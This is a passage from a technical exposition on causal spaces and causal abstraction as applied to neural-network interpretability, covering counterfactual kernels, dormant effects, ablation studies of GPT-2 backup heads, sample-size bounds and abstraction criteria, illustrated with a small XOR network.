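| a, a | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a, b | 0 | 0.2 |
| b, a | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| b, b | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In both columns, the factual token is a with probability 0.5 and the counterfactual token is a with probability 0.6, as the new axiom requires. Given a factual b, the counterfactual token is a with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the first column and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in the second. An ordinary causal space does not capture this disagreement, but here it is a difference between two kernels. A modeller can also choose an intermediate case, such as worlds that share their noise half the time, which gives 0.4.

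When nobody intervenes, both worlds have the original prompt, so their tokens always agree if they share noise. If the noise is drawn afresh, as when a user presses "regenerate", the tokens agree half the time.

### What follows from the axioms

The main theorem of *Counterfactual Spaces* is that intervening on a counterfactual causal space produces another counterfactual causal space. The proof uses the formula for hard interventions, and the theorem can fail under the broader 2023 definition of an intervention. That definition allows an intervention on the prompts of both worlds with an internal mechanism that makes the counterfactual prompt copy the factual one. Forcing the factual prompt would then change the counterfactual prompt, which violates the new axiom.

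Two further results describe relations between worlds that hold after an intervention. If two events are independent whenever the coordinates in U are forced, they are conditionally independent given U after any intervention on U. If two events coincide whenever U is forced, they coincide with probability 1 after any intervention on U. For example, the two tokens in the fresh-noise column remain independent when the counterfactual prompt is random, provided it is drawn independently of the factual prompt.

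Although an intervention in one world can't change the probabilities in the other, it can change what we infer about one world from the other. With shared noise and the same prompt, if the counterfactual token is a, the factual token is also a. After we force the new prompt in the counterfactual world, the same observation gives a probability of only 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, that the factual token is a. *Counterfactual Spaces* proves that an intervention in one world can't change such an inference when both the observation and the event of interest are in the other.

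The framework also distinguishes "what if the model had written c" from "what if someone had inserted c". If the worlds share no randomness, the three-token model gives "good" a probability of 0.74 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. *Counterfactual Spaces* makes the same distinction for a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. In the counterfactual world, the student's probability of passing is about 0.18 if we assume nothing about attendance, 0.20 if we observe the student attending and 0.24 if someone forces the student to attend. Questions based on observation are called backtracking counterfactuals because they allow the background conditions to have been different.

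### How this differs from counterfactuals in an SCM

To answer a counterfactual question with an SCM, we use the observation to update the distribution of the noise, replace the equations of the forced variables, and then run the altered equations on the updated noise. This method gave 0.2 for inverse-CDF sampling. We can turn any SCM with a unique solution into a counterfactual causal space by running two copies of it on the same noise.

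In a standard SCM, the two worlds therefore always agree if nobody intervenes. An SCM can still give 0.6 instead of 0.2 if the equation for the token uses a separate, independent noise term for each possible prompt, because changing the prompt then brings in noise that is independent of the observation. But repeating the original prompt would still produce b with certainty, so this SCM fails to describe the "regenerate" button in the same way as the three-argument kernels.

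Backtracking SCMs remove this restriction by giving each world its own noise and allowing any joint distribution over the two worlds' noise. A modeller could also write both runs as one ordinary SCM with twice as many variables. Since SCM users can get the same numbers with some extra construction, the main advantage of counterfactual spaces for sampled text is that they make the choice of joint distribution explicit.

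*Counterfactual Spaces* also gives an example that it says no SCM can represent. Without intervention, 43% of students attend the revision class and pass. Forcing a pass reduces attendance to zero, because students who learn that they will pass whatever happens stop attending. The inequality that every uniquely solvable SCM satisfies would require at least 43% to attend after a forced pass. As with forced attendance, though, an SCM could represent the same facts with an extra variable for whether students know their grade in advance.

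Many researchers follow Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which puts observation on the lowest rung, intervention on the next and counterfactuals on the highest. *Counterfactual Spaces* instead treats interventions and counterfactuals as separate additions to probability theory, so a modeller can have either without the other. For example, we can ask a counterfactual question by comparing two runs of the same prompt without intervening in either.

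None of this determines what caused a particular output, for example whether one word in a prompt made a model refuse. *Counterfactual Spaces* argues that this question differs from asking what would have happened without the word, and that answering it requires assumptions connecting observations to interventions, which its axioms do not supply.

The statistician Philip Dawid has objected to theories of counterfactuals because no data can confirm them. For example, nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. *Counterfactual Spaces* states that counterfactuals cannot be tested without further assumptions, but gives axioms for them because the subject is important. The objection has less force for a language model, because an engineer who has the stored noise can restart the program from the same state with a different prompt and read the result.

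## Whether a component has a causal effect, and how large

As x1 showed in the XOR network, an effect can stay hidden until someone also forces another coordinate. For a set of coordinates U and an event A, Park and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases:

- U has no causal effect on A if K_S(ω, A) = K_{S∖U}(ω, A) for every set S and every outcome ω.
- U has an active causal effect on A if K_U(ω, A) differs from P(A) for at least one ω.
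- U has a dormant causal effect on A if neither of these holds.

S∖U contains the coordinates of S that are not in U. "No causal effect" therefore means that adding U to an intervention never changes the probability of A, whatever other coordinates the intervention forces and whatever values it uses. Setting S = U gives K_U(ω, A) = P(A), so U cannot have both no causal effect and an active causal effect on A.

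Let U be {x1} and let A be the event y = 1. Forcing x1 alone leaves the probability of A at 1/2, so x1 has no active effect. But when x2 is forced to 1, A has probability 1/2, and also forcing x1 to 0 makes A certain. The effect of x1 on y is therefore dormant.

To find a dormant effect, we have to choose the right companions for x1, and sometimes the right values too.

| What else we force | Does forcing x1 as well ever change the probability of y = 1? |
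|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| x2 | Yes |
| h1 | Yes |
| h2 | Only if h2 is 1/2 or −1/2 |
| x2 and h1 | Yes |
| x2 and h2 | Yes |
| h1 and h2 | No |
| x2, h1 and h2 | No |

The row for h2 shows why the definition covers all values. When the network runs normally, h2 is always 0 or 1, and x1 makes no difference to the probability of y = 1 at either value. If we set h2 to 1/2, the output is h1 − 1, so y = 1 requires both bits to be 1. This has probability 1/4 if x1 is free and 0 if we force x1 to 0.

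Park and colleagues also define effects "given" another set V, where "given" means that someone forces V. U has no causal effect on A given V if

K_{S∪V}(ω, A) = K_{(S∪V)∖(U∖V)}(ω, A), for every S and every ω

For example, x1 has an active effect on y given x2, but no effect on y given {h1, h2}, because the network computes y from the two hidden units alone.

If neither U nor V has a causal effect on A, their union has none either. But two components can have an active effect together when neither has one alone, as the two input bits do on y. A researcher who tests components one at a time and finds no active effects therefore cannot conclude that the whole group is irrelevant.

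### Single ablations and backup components

Most ablation studies would detect x1's effect because they compare the changed run with a normal run on the same input, and flipping x1 while x2 stays fixed always changes the XOR network's output. An effect is harder to detect when one component compensates for the loss of another.

The earlier version of the network with a third hidden unit, h3, behaves this way, since it still computes XOR after we set only h2 to 0. Setting only h3 to 0 also changes nothing, because h3 is already 0 on every normal run. If we set both to 0, the output for (1, 1) is 2 instead of 0. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that both could be removed.

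Researchers have measured this kind of compensation, called self-repair, in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, which might have explained the redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of its training data, using the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair.

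The best-documented example is in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of completing sentences about John and Mary with the right name. Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one is originally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads that compensate for their loss. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

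Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when ablated. They distinguish the two by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three name-movers, and ranking candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranks a documented backup above another head with probability 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, where guessing scores 0.5.

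As a control, they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, which did similar damage. The score fell to about 0.40, so the method finds backups for a particular set of heads, not heads that respond to damage in general. But a researcher has to supply that set. With 141 candidates, the method takes 284 measurements, while testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 and every group of three 487,344.

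Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, but they use the word differently from its definition for causal spaces. An ablation tests only one replacement value, so it can miss an active effect that occurs at another. In the modified XOR network, setting h3 to 0 changes nothing, but forcing it to 1 lowers the output by 2, so h3 has an active effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups are active all along. They take pairs of true and false statements that differ in one detail, and a neuron whose activation helps the model tell them apart. They then set this neuron to

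a(λ) = m − λ·Δ/2

where m is the midpoint of its activations on the two statements and Δ is the difference between them. The value λ = 1 leaves the neuron as it was, λ = 0 removes its information about truth, and λ = −1 gives it the activation from the opposite statement. Zero ablation and mean ablation also correspond to values of λ, but the data determine which ones.

For each λ, they measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer, and they find that the contribution is close to a linear function, c + γλ. If c = 1 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1 when the network runs normally (λ = 1) and +1 when λ = 0. In an ablation study, the component would appear to start helping when the first neuron fails, although its response to that neuron is the same throughout.

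In four language models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across models. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same linear pattern, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those seven heads, but it leaves the other three unexplained, and the lines hold only for λ between −1 and 1.

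More than one mechanism may compensate for a removed component. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less, until the suppression was almost gone by the tenth removal.

### Exact absence of an effect is rare

A dormant effect depends on an exact equality, which a tiny change can break. Suppose each input bit of the XOR network is 1 with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5. Without intervention, y = 1 has probability 0.499998. Forcing x1 to 0 raises this to 0.501, so x1 now has an active effect, but it is far too small to matter.

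Changing a weight can have the same result. If the weight from x1 to h1 is 1.01 instead of 1, the network outputs 1.01 for the input (1, 0) and 0.01 for (1, 1). Only the input (0, 1) now gives exactly 1. Forcing x1 to 0 therefore raises the probability of y = 1 from 1/4 to 1/2. But x1 still has no active effect on the event "y is above 1/2", which has probability 1/2 whether we force x1 to 0 or 1.

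Training is much more likely to produce a weight like 1.01 than a weight of exactly 1. In a trained transformer, forcing almost any component that feeds into the output to a different value will slightly change some token's probability. The definitions also allow forced values of any size, and a large enough activation can usually disrupt everything downstream. When a component has no effect at all, the reason is usually the architecture. In a single pass through GPT-2, for example, a head in layer 5 has no effect on the heads in layers 1 to 4. We can see this from the architecture without running an experiment, so the yes-or-no definitions are little help in identifying which components are important.

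### Effects of particular values on particular events

*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* defines the effect on A of forcing one particular value on U, rather than the effect of the set U as a whole. An outcome ω has no active effect on A if K_U(ω, A) = P(A), and an event B has none if this holds for every ω in B.

The motivation comes from images and text, where the raw variables are pixels and tokens. People may want to know what makes an image contain a cat, but few want to know the effect of one pixel. Similarly, prompts obviously affect whether a language model writes about sport, so it is more useful to ask which prompts do.

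This version also fits ablation better, because a zero ablation tests the active effect of only one value. In the XOR network with h3, h2 = 0 has no active effect on y, but h2 = 1 has one. The effect of h2 = 0 is dormant, because it appears once we also force h3 to 0.

The paper distinguishes post-intervention effects from conditional effects. A post-intervention effect is one that remains after someone forces other coordinates, which the 2023 paper called an effect "given" V. A conditional effect is one that appears among runs where someone observes a further event G. In the original XOR network, forcing x1 to 0 has a post-intervention effect on y but no conditional one. If we force h1 to 1, y = 1 has probability 3/4, and also forcing x1 to 0 raises this to 1. If we instead observe h1 = 1, y is certain to be 1, and forcing x1 makes no difference.

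A conditional effect given an event G is defined only if G has positive probability both with and without the intervention. This requirement often fails in a deterministic network. For example, the effect of x1 = 0 among runs where h2 = 1 is undefined, because no run has h2 = 1 after we force x1 to 0.

Conditioning can also reveal effects that an average over all texts hides. Suppose a prompt asks a language model for a politically progressive text. If hardly any texts are political, this prompt has almost no effect on the probability of a conservative text. But among prompts that ask for political writing, conservative texts are reasonably common, and forcing the progressive prompt makes them much rarer.

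### Measuring the size of an effect

To measure strength, *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* defines a mean effect score:

f(P^do(U,Q)(A)) − f(P(A))

The function f rises from −1/2 at probability 0 to 1/2 at probability 1 and treats an event and its complement symmetrically. If f(p) = p − 1/2, the score is the change in probability. Another choice is f(p) = sinh(p − 1/2) / (2·sinh(1/2)), which gives slightly more weight to changes near 0 and 1. It would suit someone who cares more about an impossible output becoming possible than about a common one becoming a little more common.

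These are the scores for forcing h2 to 0 in the original XOR network:

| Event | Probability before | Probability after | Score with linear f | Score with sinh f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −0.250 | −0.242 |
| y = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| y = 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.258 |
| The output is correct | 1 | 3/4 | −0.250 | −0.258 |

Judged only by y = 1, the ablation appears to have no effect. The event "the output is correct" is more informative because it depends on both the input and the output.

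Effects can also cancel out in the mean effect score. Suppose we have already forced x2 to 0, so that y equals x1. Forcing x1 to 1 raises the probability that y = 1 by 1/2, and forcing x1 to 0 lowers that probability by 1/2. If we choose between the two interventions by flipping a fair coin, the score is 0.

The paper's maximum effect score avoids cancellation by using the value in a chosen event B that changes the probability the most. If B contains only the natural values of h2, the most damaging value is h2 = 1, which leaves the output correct on a quarter of runs, for a linear score of −3/4. If B contains all real numbers, we can force h2 to 1/2, which makes every output wrong and gives a score of −1. Most components would probably do badly if B is this wide, since almost any of them can break a network if forced far enough, so it seems sensible to restrict B to values that the component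 takes in practice.

To compare whole distributions, the paper replaces the difference between two probabilities with any measure of how two distributions differ. When that measure is the difference in means and the baseline is "no treatment", the result is the average treatment effect. The same difference within a subgroup is the conditional average treatment effect.

The choice of baseline can considerably change the size of an effect. In the paper's main example, travel insurance costs 30 Swiss francs and protects against an accident that costs 1,000. Travellers pay 21.55 francs on average when they decide for themselves, 30 when someone makes them buy insurance and 15 when someone prevents it. Compulsory insurance therefore raises the average by 8.45 francs compared with letting travellers decide, but by 15 francs compared with preventing them from buying it, which is the average treatment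 effect. Compulsory insurance also removes all variation in what travellers pay, which a difference in means does not measure.

Interpretability researchers usually compare an ablated network with the normal one, so the ordinary situation is their natural baseline. But none of these scores solves the problem of dormant effects. The score of x1 for the event y = 1 is 0 at both values of x1 unless we first force something else.

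### How many runs a measurement takes

The paper does not discuss how to estimate kernel values. A kernel value such as K_U(ω, A) is an average over everything the intervention leaves random, namely the input and, in a model that samples its output, the random draws. We can compute this average exactly for the XOR network from four runs, but for a language model we usually have to estimate it by running the model on a sample of inputs and counting how often A occurs.

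Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size. To estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.0002, which rounds up to the 18,445 runs given earlier. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many runs, and no finite number of runs can establish that an effect is exactly zero. A researcher can show only that it is probably smaller than some margin.

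The guarantee also assumes that the researcher chooses n in advance. In practice, people often look at the results after 100 runs, then after 500, and stop when the answer seems clear. Each extra look raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however often someone checks them.

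A simple version divides the permitted error among the checks, giving 6δ/(π²n²) to the check after n runs, so that the total is δ. This makes the interval wider, and by this formula a margin of 0.01 takes about 139,400 runs instead of 18,445.

Asiaee's second version usually needs far fewer runs. It is based on a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the true average is m. If the claim is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rejects m once the money reaches 20. Suppose m is a 10% rate of disagreement between two networks, and the networks agree on every run. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 runs are enough to reject m. The actual method starts with smaller bets and needed 64 runs in this case.

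Asiaee tested both versions on two kinds of claim. The first concerned a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. Asiaee reduced one of its layers from 512 units to fewer, then swapped some of the remaining units' activations between images in both the original and the reduced network. Fidelity is the share of these trials in which the two networks gave the same answer. The second kind of claim concerned GPT-2 small's name task, where Asiaee used the normalised recovery score to measure the effect of restoring a group of heads.

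| Claim tested | Estimate | Runs needed, Hoeffding version | Runs needed, betting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 256 units with the most variable activations, fidelity at least 0.90 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digits, units merged into 256, fidelity at least 0.95 | 0.984 | 9,849 | 342 |
| Names, 3 heads, recovery at least 0.90 | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 |
| Names, 13 heads, recovery at least 0.90 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |
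| Names, 13 heads, recovery at least 0.95 | 0.972 | More than 2,000 | 357 |

The digit results in the table come from trials that swapped each unit with probability 0.1. When the probability was 0.5, no reduced network reached a fidelity of 0.90, and the highest was 0.689.

Asiaee also sampled more heavily from interventions that seemed likely to fail, using weights to correct for the uneven sampling. The benefits were modest at best. Showing that a poor reduced network had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary random sampling and 118 with the version that learned from earlier failures. Certifying a borderline good network took a median of 1,217 runs with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the other version.

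Even a precise estimate measures only the effect of the specific intervention used. Restoring the three name-mover heads recovers 96% of GPT-2's normal preference, while removing them in Gong and colleagues' experiment reduces that preference by only about 11%. These numbers can both be right because the three heads are nearly enough to produce the behaviour in a corrupted run, but other heads largely compensate when they are removed.

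Searching for important components takes many more runs than testing one. If a researcher examines all 144 heads and wants a 95% chance that every estimate is within 0.01, the simplest correction divides δ by 144. Hoeffding's formula then requires 43,294 runs per head, or about 6.2 million in total. For all 10,296 pairs of heads, the formula requires 64,642 runs per pair, or about 666 million in total. Almost all of this increase comes from the number of pairs, since δ appears only inside a logarithm. Testing every pair may still miss a dormant effect that appears only in a larger group.

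## When a simpler algorithm is an abstraction of a network

Feucht and colleagues' account of how Llama works out a month has two steps, but Llama performs billions of operations. To judge such an account, we need to know when a model with a few variables correctly describes one with many. Buchholz and colleagues answer this for causal spaces with a type of map between two spaces, called a causal transformation.

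### Causal transformations

Let C¹ be the detailed causal space, with coordinates T¹, and let C² be the simpler one, with coordinates T². A causal transformation consists of a map ρ, which assigns every coordinate in T¹ to a coordinate in T², and a kernel κ, which takes each outcome of C¹ to a probability law on the outcomes of C². When C² is a summary of C¹, κ is usually an ordinary function f, and the pair (f, ρ) must then satisfy three conditions:

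1. **Admissibility.** The value f gives to a coordinate of C² depends only on the detailed coordinates that ρ assigns to it.
2. **Distributional consistency.** Pushing P¹ through f gives P².
3. **Interventional consistency.** For every set S of simple coordinates, every detailed outcome ω and every event A in C², K¹_{ρ⁻¹(S)}(ω, f⁻¹(A)) = K²_S(f(ω), A).

Here ρ⁻¹(S) contains the detailed coordinates that ρ assigns to S, and f⁻¹(A) contains the detailed outcomes that f sends into A. The third condition means that we get the same probabilities whether we intervene on the detailed system and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then intervene on the simple system. For a random κ, the condition becomes

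∫ K¹_{ρ⁻¹(S)}(ω, dω′) κ(ω′, A) = ∫ κ(ω, dω′) K²_S(ω′, A)

for sets S and events A that involve only coordinates in the range of ρ.

A transformation is an abstraction if ρ reaches every coordinate of C². It is a perfect abstraction if, in addition, κ is a function f that reaches every outcome of C².

Inclusions require random kernels because they map a part of a system into the whole and draw the missing coordinates at random. Buchholz and colleagues also define the product of two causal spaces, which places two unrelated systems side by side so that neither has a causal effect on the other.

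### Four variables reduced to two

Buchholz and colleagues illustrate an abstraction with four variables:

X1 = N1, X2 = N2, Y1 = 3·X1 + X2 + U1, Y2 = X2 + U2

All four noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The simpler system has two variables, X = N and Y = 3X + U, where N has variance 2 and U has variance 5. The map f sets X to X1 + X2 and Y to Y1 + 2·Y2.

To check the conditions, we substitute the equations:

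Y1 + 2·Y2 = 3·X1 + 3·X2 + U1 + 2·U2 = 3·(X1 + X2) + (U1 + 2·U2)

The last bracket has variance 1 + 4 = 5, as U does. In both systems, X has variance 2, Y has variance 9·2 + 5 = 23, and their covariance is 6, so the distributions are the same. If someone forces X1 and X2 to x1 and x2, the summary Y1 + 2·Y2 has mean 3·(x1 + x2) and variance 5. Y has the same mean and variance in the simple system when someone forces X to x1 + x2. Forcing Y1 and Y2 has no effect on X1 and X2, just as forcing Y has no effect on X.

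Buchholz and colleagues call interventional consistency "quite restrictive to satisfy" and say that the normal distributions are crucial here. The condition is restrictive, but in this example the coefficients matter more than the distributions. With any other independent noise terms, we could give N the law of N1 + N2 and U the law of U1 + 2·U2, and every step above would still work. But if f used Y1 + Y2 instead, forcing (X1, X2) to (1, 0) would give this sum a mean of 3, and forcing it to (0, 1) would give a mean of 2. X is 1 in both cases, so no kernel for X could reproduce both results. If Y2 has weight c, the mean is 3·x1 + (1 + c)·x2, which is a function of x1 + x2 only when c = 2.

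### What a perfect abstraction guarantees

Once we have chosen f and ρ, they form a perfect abstraction for at most one simpler causal space C², because every outcome of C² is f(ω) for some ω, and so interventional consistency fixes all its kernels. A researcher therefore chooses how to group and label the parts of a network, and the network determines how the labels affect each other. For some choices, no such space exists, as with Y1 + Y2.

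Interventions carry over too. Suppose we intervene on all the detailed coordinates that belong to some set U² of simple ones, using a law Q¹ and an internal mechanism L¹. If L¹ is compatible with the labels, we can push both through f and make the corresponding intervention on C². The two altered spaces are again related by a perfect abstraction. (The paper states the compatibility condition for all detailed events, which would exclude any f that merges settings of the forced coordinates. The proof needs it only for events that C² can express.)

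A perfect abstraction of a network therefore remains perfect when the dataset changes, provided that the abstraction leaves the input unchanged and the space already contains the new inputs and the activations they produce. The size of an ablation's effect, however, can change with the dataset, as we saw with h2.

Buchholz and colleagues also prove three results about effects and sources:

- If a group of detailed coordinates has no causal effect on another group, the corresponding simple coordinates have none either.
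- If a simple coordinate has an active effect on another, so does the group of detailed coordinates behind it.
- If one group is a source of another, the same is true of their summaries.

Any effect in an abstraction therefore corresponds to an effect in the original space, but the abstraction may omit some of the original's effects. In the extreme case, C² has only one outcome and so contains no effects. If a variable in an algorithm affects the answer, the neurons corresponding to that variable jointly affect the answer, though each neuron may not affect it individually.

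Summaries can be built in stages, since an abstraction followed by another causal transformation is a causal transformation. One could group neurons into features, then features into the variables of an algorithm, and check each stage separately. If the first map is an inclusion, however, the combined map may not be a causal transformation. For example, let X1, X2 and a noise term be independent and standard normal, and let Y be the sum of all three. A researcher who knows only X1 and Y can fill in X2 from its conditional law, which has mean (Y − X1)/2, and then replace X1 and X2 with their sum. Each map is a causal transformation, but the combination is not. X1 + X2 should depend only on X1, the one original coordinate assigned to it, but the filled-in X2 also depends on Y.

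### Does the XOR network count?

h1 equals the number of ones in the input, so a natural hypothesis is that the hidden layer counts them. As an algorithm, this has one intermediate variable c, equal to x1 + x2, and outputs 1 if c = 1 and 0 otherwise. The network's hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) correspond to c = 0, 1 and 2.

Interpretability researchers usually test such a hypothesis with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input, but replace the activation that supposedly holds c with its value from a run on a donor input. They make the same replacement in the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The XOR network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and donor.

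| Part of the network patched | Trials that agree with the counting algorithm | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| h1 only | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| h2 only | 6 of 16 | 37.5% |

The perfect score for the whole layer is weaker evidence than it looks. The network computes y from the hidden layer alone, so patching that layer always produces the donor's output. Any correct algorithm that passes all its information through one variable would score 100%, including one whose hidden variable r already holds the answer (y = r).

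Interventional consistency is a stricter test because it covers every value of h1 and h2, including those that never occur naturally. The counting hypothesis fails this test if we keep the two units as separate coordinates and assign both to c. Setting (h1, h2) to (0, 1) gives y = −2, but the algorithm outputs only 0 or 1, so no value of c can be right for this state. The other hypothesis passes because, if we set r = h1 − 2·h2, the output equals r for all real h1 and h2.

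We could try to keep the counting hypothesis by treating any output above 1/2 as 1 and all others as 0. A suitable f then exists, but it has to label the state (2, 0) as "one", because the network's output there is 2. The label would then mean only that the output is above 1/2, not that the network had counted one bit.

The other way to make it work is to make the hidden layer a single coordinate that can take only three values, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and to let y be only 0 or 1. Both changes are necessary, since a single coordinate that could take any pair of numbers would still include (0, 1). The map to c = 0, 1 and 2 is then a perfect abstraction, and by the uniqueness result, c = 1 must give y = 1. But a space that merges the two units can't describe an ablation of h2 alone. The abstraction also does little more than rename three states, and the labels "red", "green" and "blue" would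 satisfy the definition equally well.

### Abstraction between structural causal models

Most of the theory of abstraction concerns SCMs. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations, which use a function τ from detailed states to simple states and a function ω from allowed interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the simple one. As with causal transformations, intervening on the detailed model and then applying τ must give the same distribution as applying ω and then intervening on the simple model.

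*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the definition with 99 voters and two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The simple model replaces the individual votes with three group totals and keeps only the winner of the vote. Interventions are allowed only on the advertisements, because it would be unclear how to translate an intervention such as "make voter 3 vote yes" into one on a group total.

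Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations can relate models that most people would consider significantly different, because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between the equations and the separate map ω can hide differences between the interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example where an exact transformation still holds even though the simple model has lost the causal relationship between two variables.

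Beckers and Halpern therefore propose a series of stricter definitions:

- A uniform transformation compares deterministic models, so that no particular choice of probabilities can hide a difference.
- An abstraction derives the map between interventions from τ.
- A strong abstraction takes every intervention on the simple model into account.
- A constructive abstraction is a strong one that divides the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each simple variable.

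The last definition is the closest to a perfect abstraction of causal spaces, where ρ defines the groups. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Beckers and Halpern conjectured, roughly, that every strong abstraction is constructive. If they are right, allowing all interventions on the simple model requires such groups.

Interpretability researchers allow a constructive abstraction to leave some neurons unused, but ρ must assign every coordinate of the network to some part of the algorithm. This matters in practice because an algorithm for choosing between two names will not account for most of a language model. We would first have to take a marginal causal space for the relevant components and then look for a perfect abstraction of that space.

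Massidda and colleagues extended SCM abstraction to soft interventions in 2023. Causal spaces already cover these through L, provided that the compatibility condition holds and U reaches back to the input. For example, suppose we change the XOR network's hidden layer so that it takes the state for c = 0 when both bits are 1, and the state for c = 2 when both are 0. If U contains the input and the layer, this corresponds to replacing the rule for c with 2 − x1 − x2. Changing the bias of h2 from −1 to 0 has no counterpart in the counting algorithm, because it produces the states (1, 1) and (2, 2), which match no value of c.

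### Whether the criticism applies to causal spaces

Buchholz and colleagues claim that Beckers and Halpern's criticism does not apply to causal spaces. Interventional consistency must hold for every outcome ω, whatever P is, so they argue that a choice of probabilities can't hide a difference. They also consider all interventions instead of a chosen list.

The claim about probabilities is only partly right, because a kernel is an average over whatever the intervention leaves random. If we keep only x1 and y from the XOR network and the inputs are fair, x1 and y are independent fair bits, and forcing either one leaves the other fair. A system in which y is a fair coin toss unrelated to x1 has the same causal space, so the identity map is a perfect abstraction between the two. They match only because x2 is fair. If x2 were biased, forcing x1 would change the odds of y in the XOR network but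 not in the other system.

An engineer who can set x2 would call these different systems, though Buchholz and colleagues could reply that they treat kernels as basic and so count them as the same. For a deterministic network, keeping the whole input as a coordinate solves the problem. Interventional consistency then has to hold for each input separately, with no randomness left to average over.

Causal spaces answer the objection about interventions better, because ρ determines which interventions correspond. In the voting example, someone can even force all 33 votes in a group, since the result depends only on their total. But "all interventions" here means all interventions that force whole groups, so forcing one voter, or one neuron in a layer treated as a single coordinate, still has no counterpart in the simple model. The modeller can therefore still exclude inconvenient interventions,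 now through the choice of groups instead of ω.

### When the map does the work

In a neural network, the variables of an algorithm rarely match individual neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents abstraction between structural causal models as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, and extends it to concepts spread across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) puts this extension into practice by swapping activations along learned axes. This raises the question of which changes of axes to allow.

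Measure theory allows far too many maps from a network to a simpler algorithm. A causal space describes its outcomes only through events and probabilities, so it leaves out distance, linearity and dimension. The activation vector at each token position in the smallest GPT-2 contains 768 real numbers. A standard theorem gives a one-to-one match between such vectors and single real numbers that is measurable in both directions. Roughly, two numbers can be combined by interleaving their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. A coordinate with 768 dimensions is therefore equivalent, in a causal space, to one with a single dimension.

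The earlier version of the XOR network with a weight of 1.01 from x1 to h1 shows why this is a problem. It still computes XOR if we count any output above 1/2 as 1, but each input now has its own hidden state. One hypothesis is that the layer stores the two input bits in separate variables, a and b, and that the output compares them. We can define a and b with a lookup table.

| Input | Hidden state (h1, h2) | a | b | Raw output |
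|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.01 |
| (1, 1) | (2.01, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

To swap a between two runs, we look up the donor's a and the base's b, then set the layer to the state in the row with those values. The hypothesis has an IIA of 100%. But the only trace of the difference between the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) is the 0.01 in h1, which hardly affects the output, and the lookup table turns this tiny difference into a complete change of state.

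No linear map can do this. Let t be the change in output from swapping a linear part of the layer when the donor's h1 is 1 larger than the base's and their h2 values are equal. With base (0, 0) and donor (1, 0), the output becomes 1.01·t. The hypothesis requires this to be above 1/2, so t must be positive. With base (0, 1) and donor (1, 0), the output becomes 1 + 0.01·t, which must be at most 1/2 because both a and b are 1. That requires t to be −50 or less, so no value of t satisfies both cases.

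Requiring consistency at every activation, including unnatural ones, does not help. The hidden states with an output above 1/2 form an uncountable set, as do the pairs of real numbers (a, b) in which exactly one number is above 1/2. We can match these two sets measurably, do the same for their complements, and still send the four natural states to the rows of the table. In the new coordinates, the comparison algorithm is correct for every value we could force, so it is a perfect abstraction.

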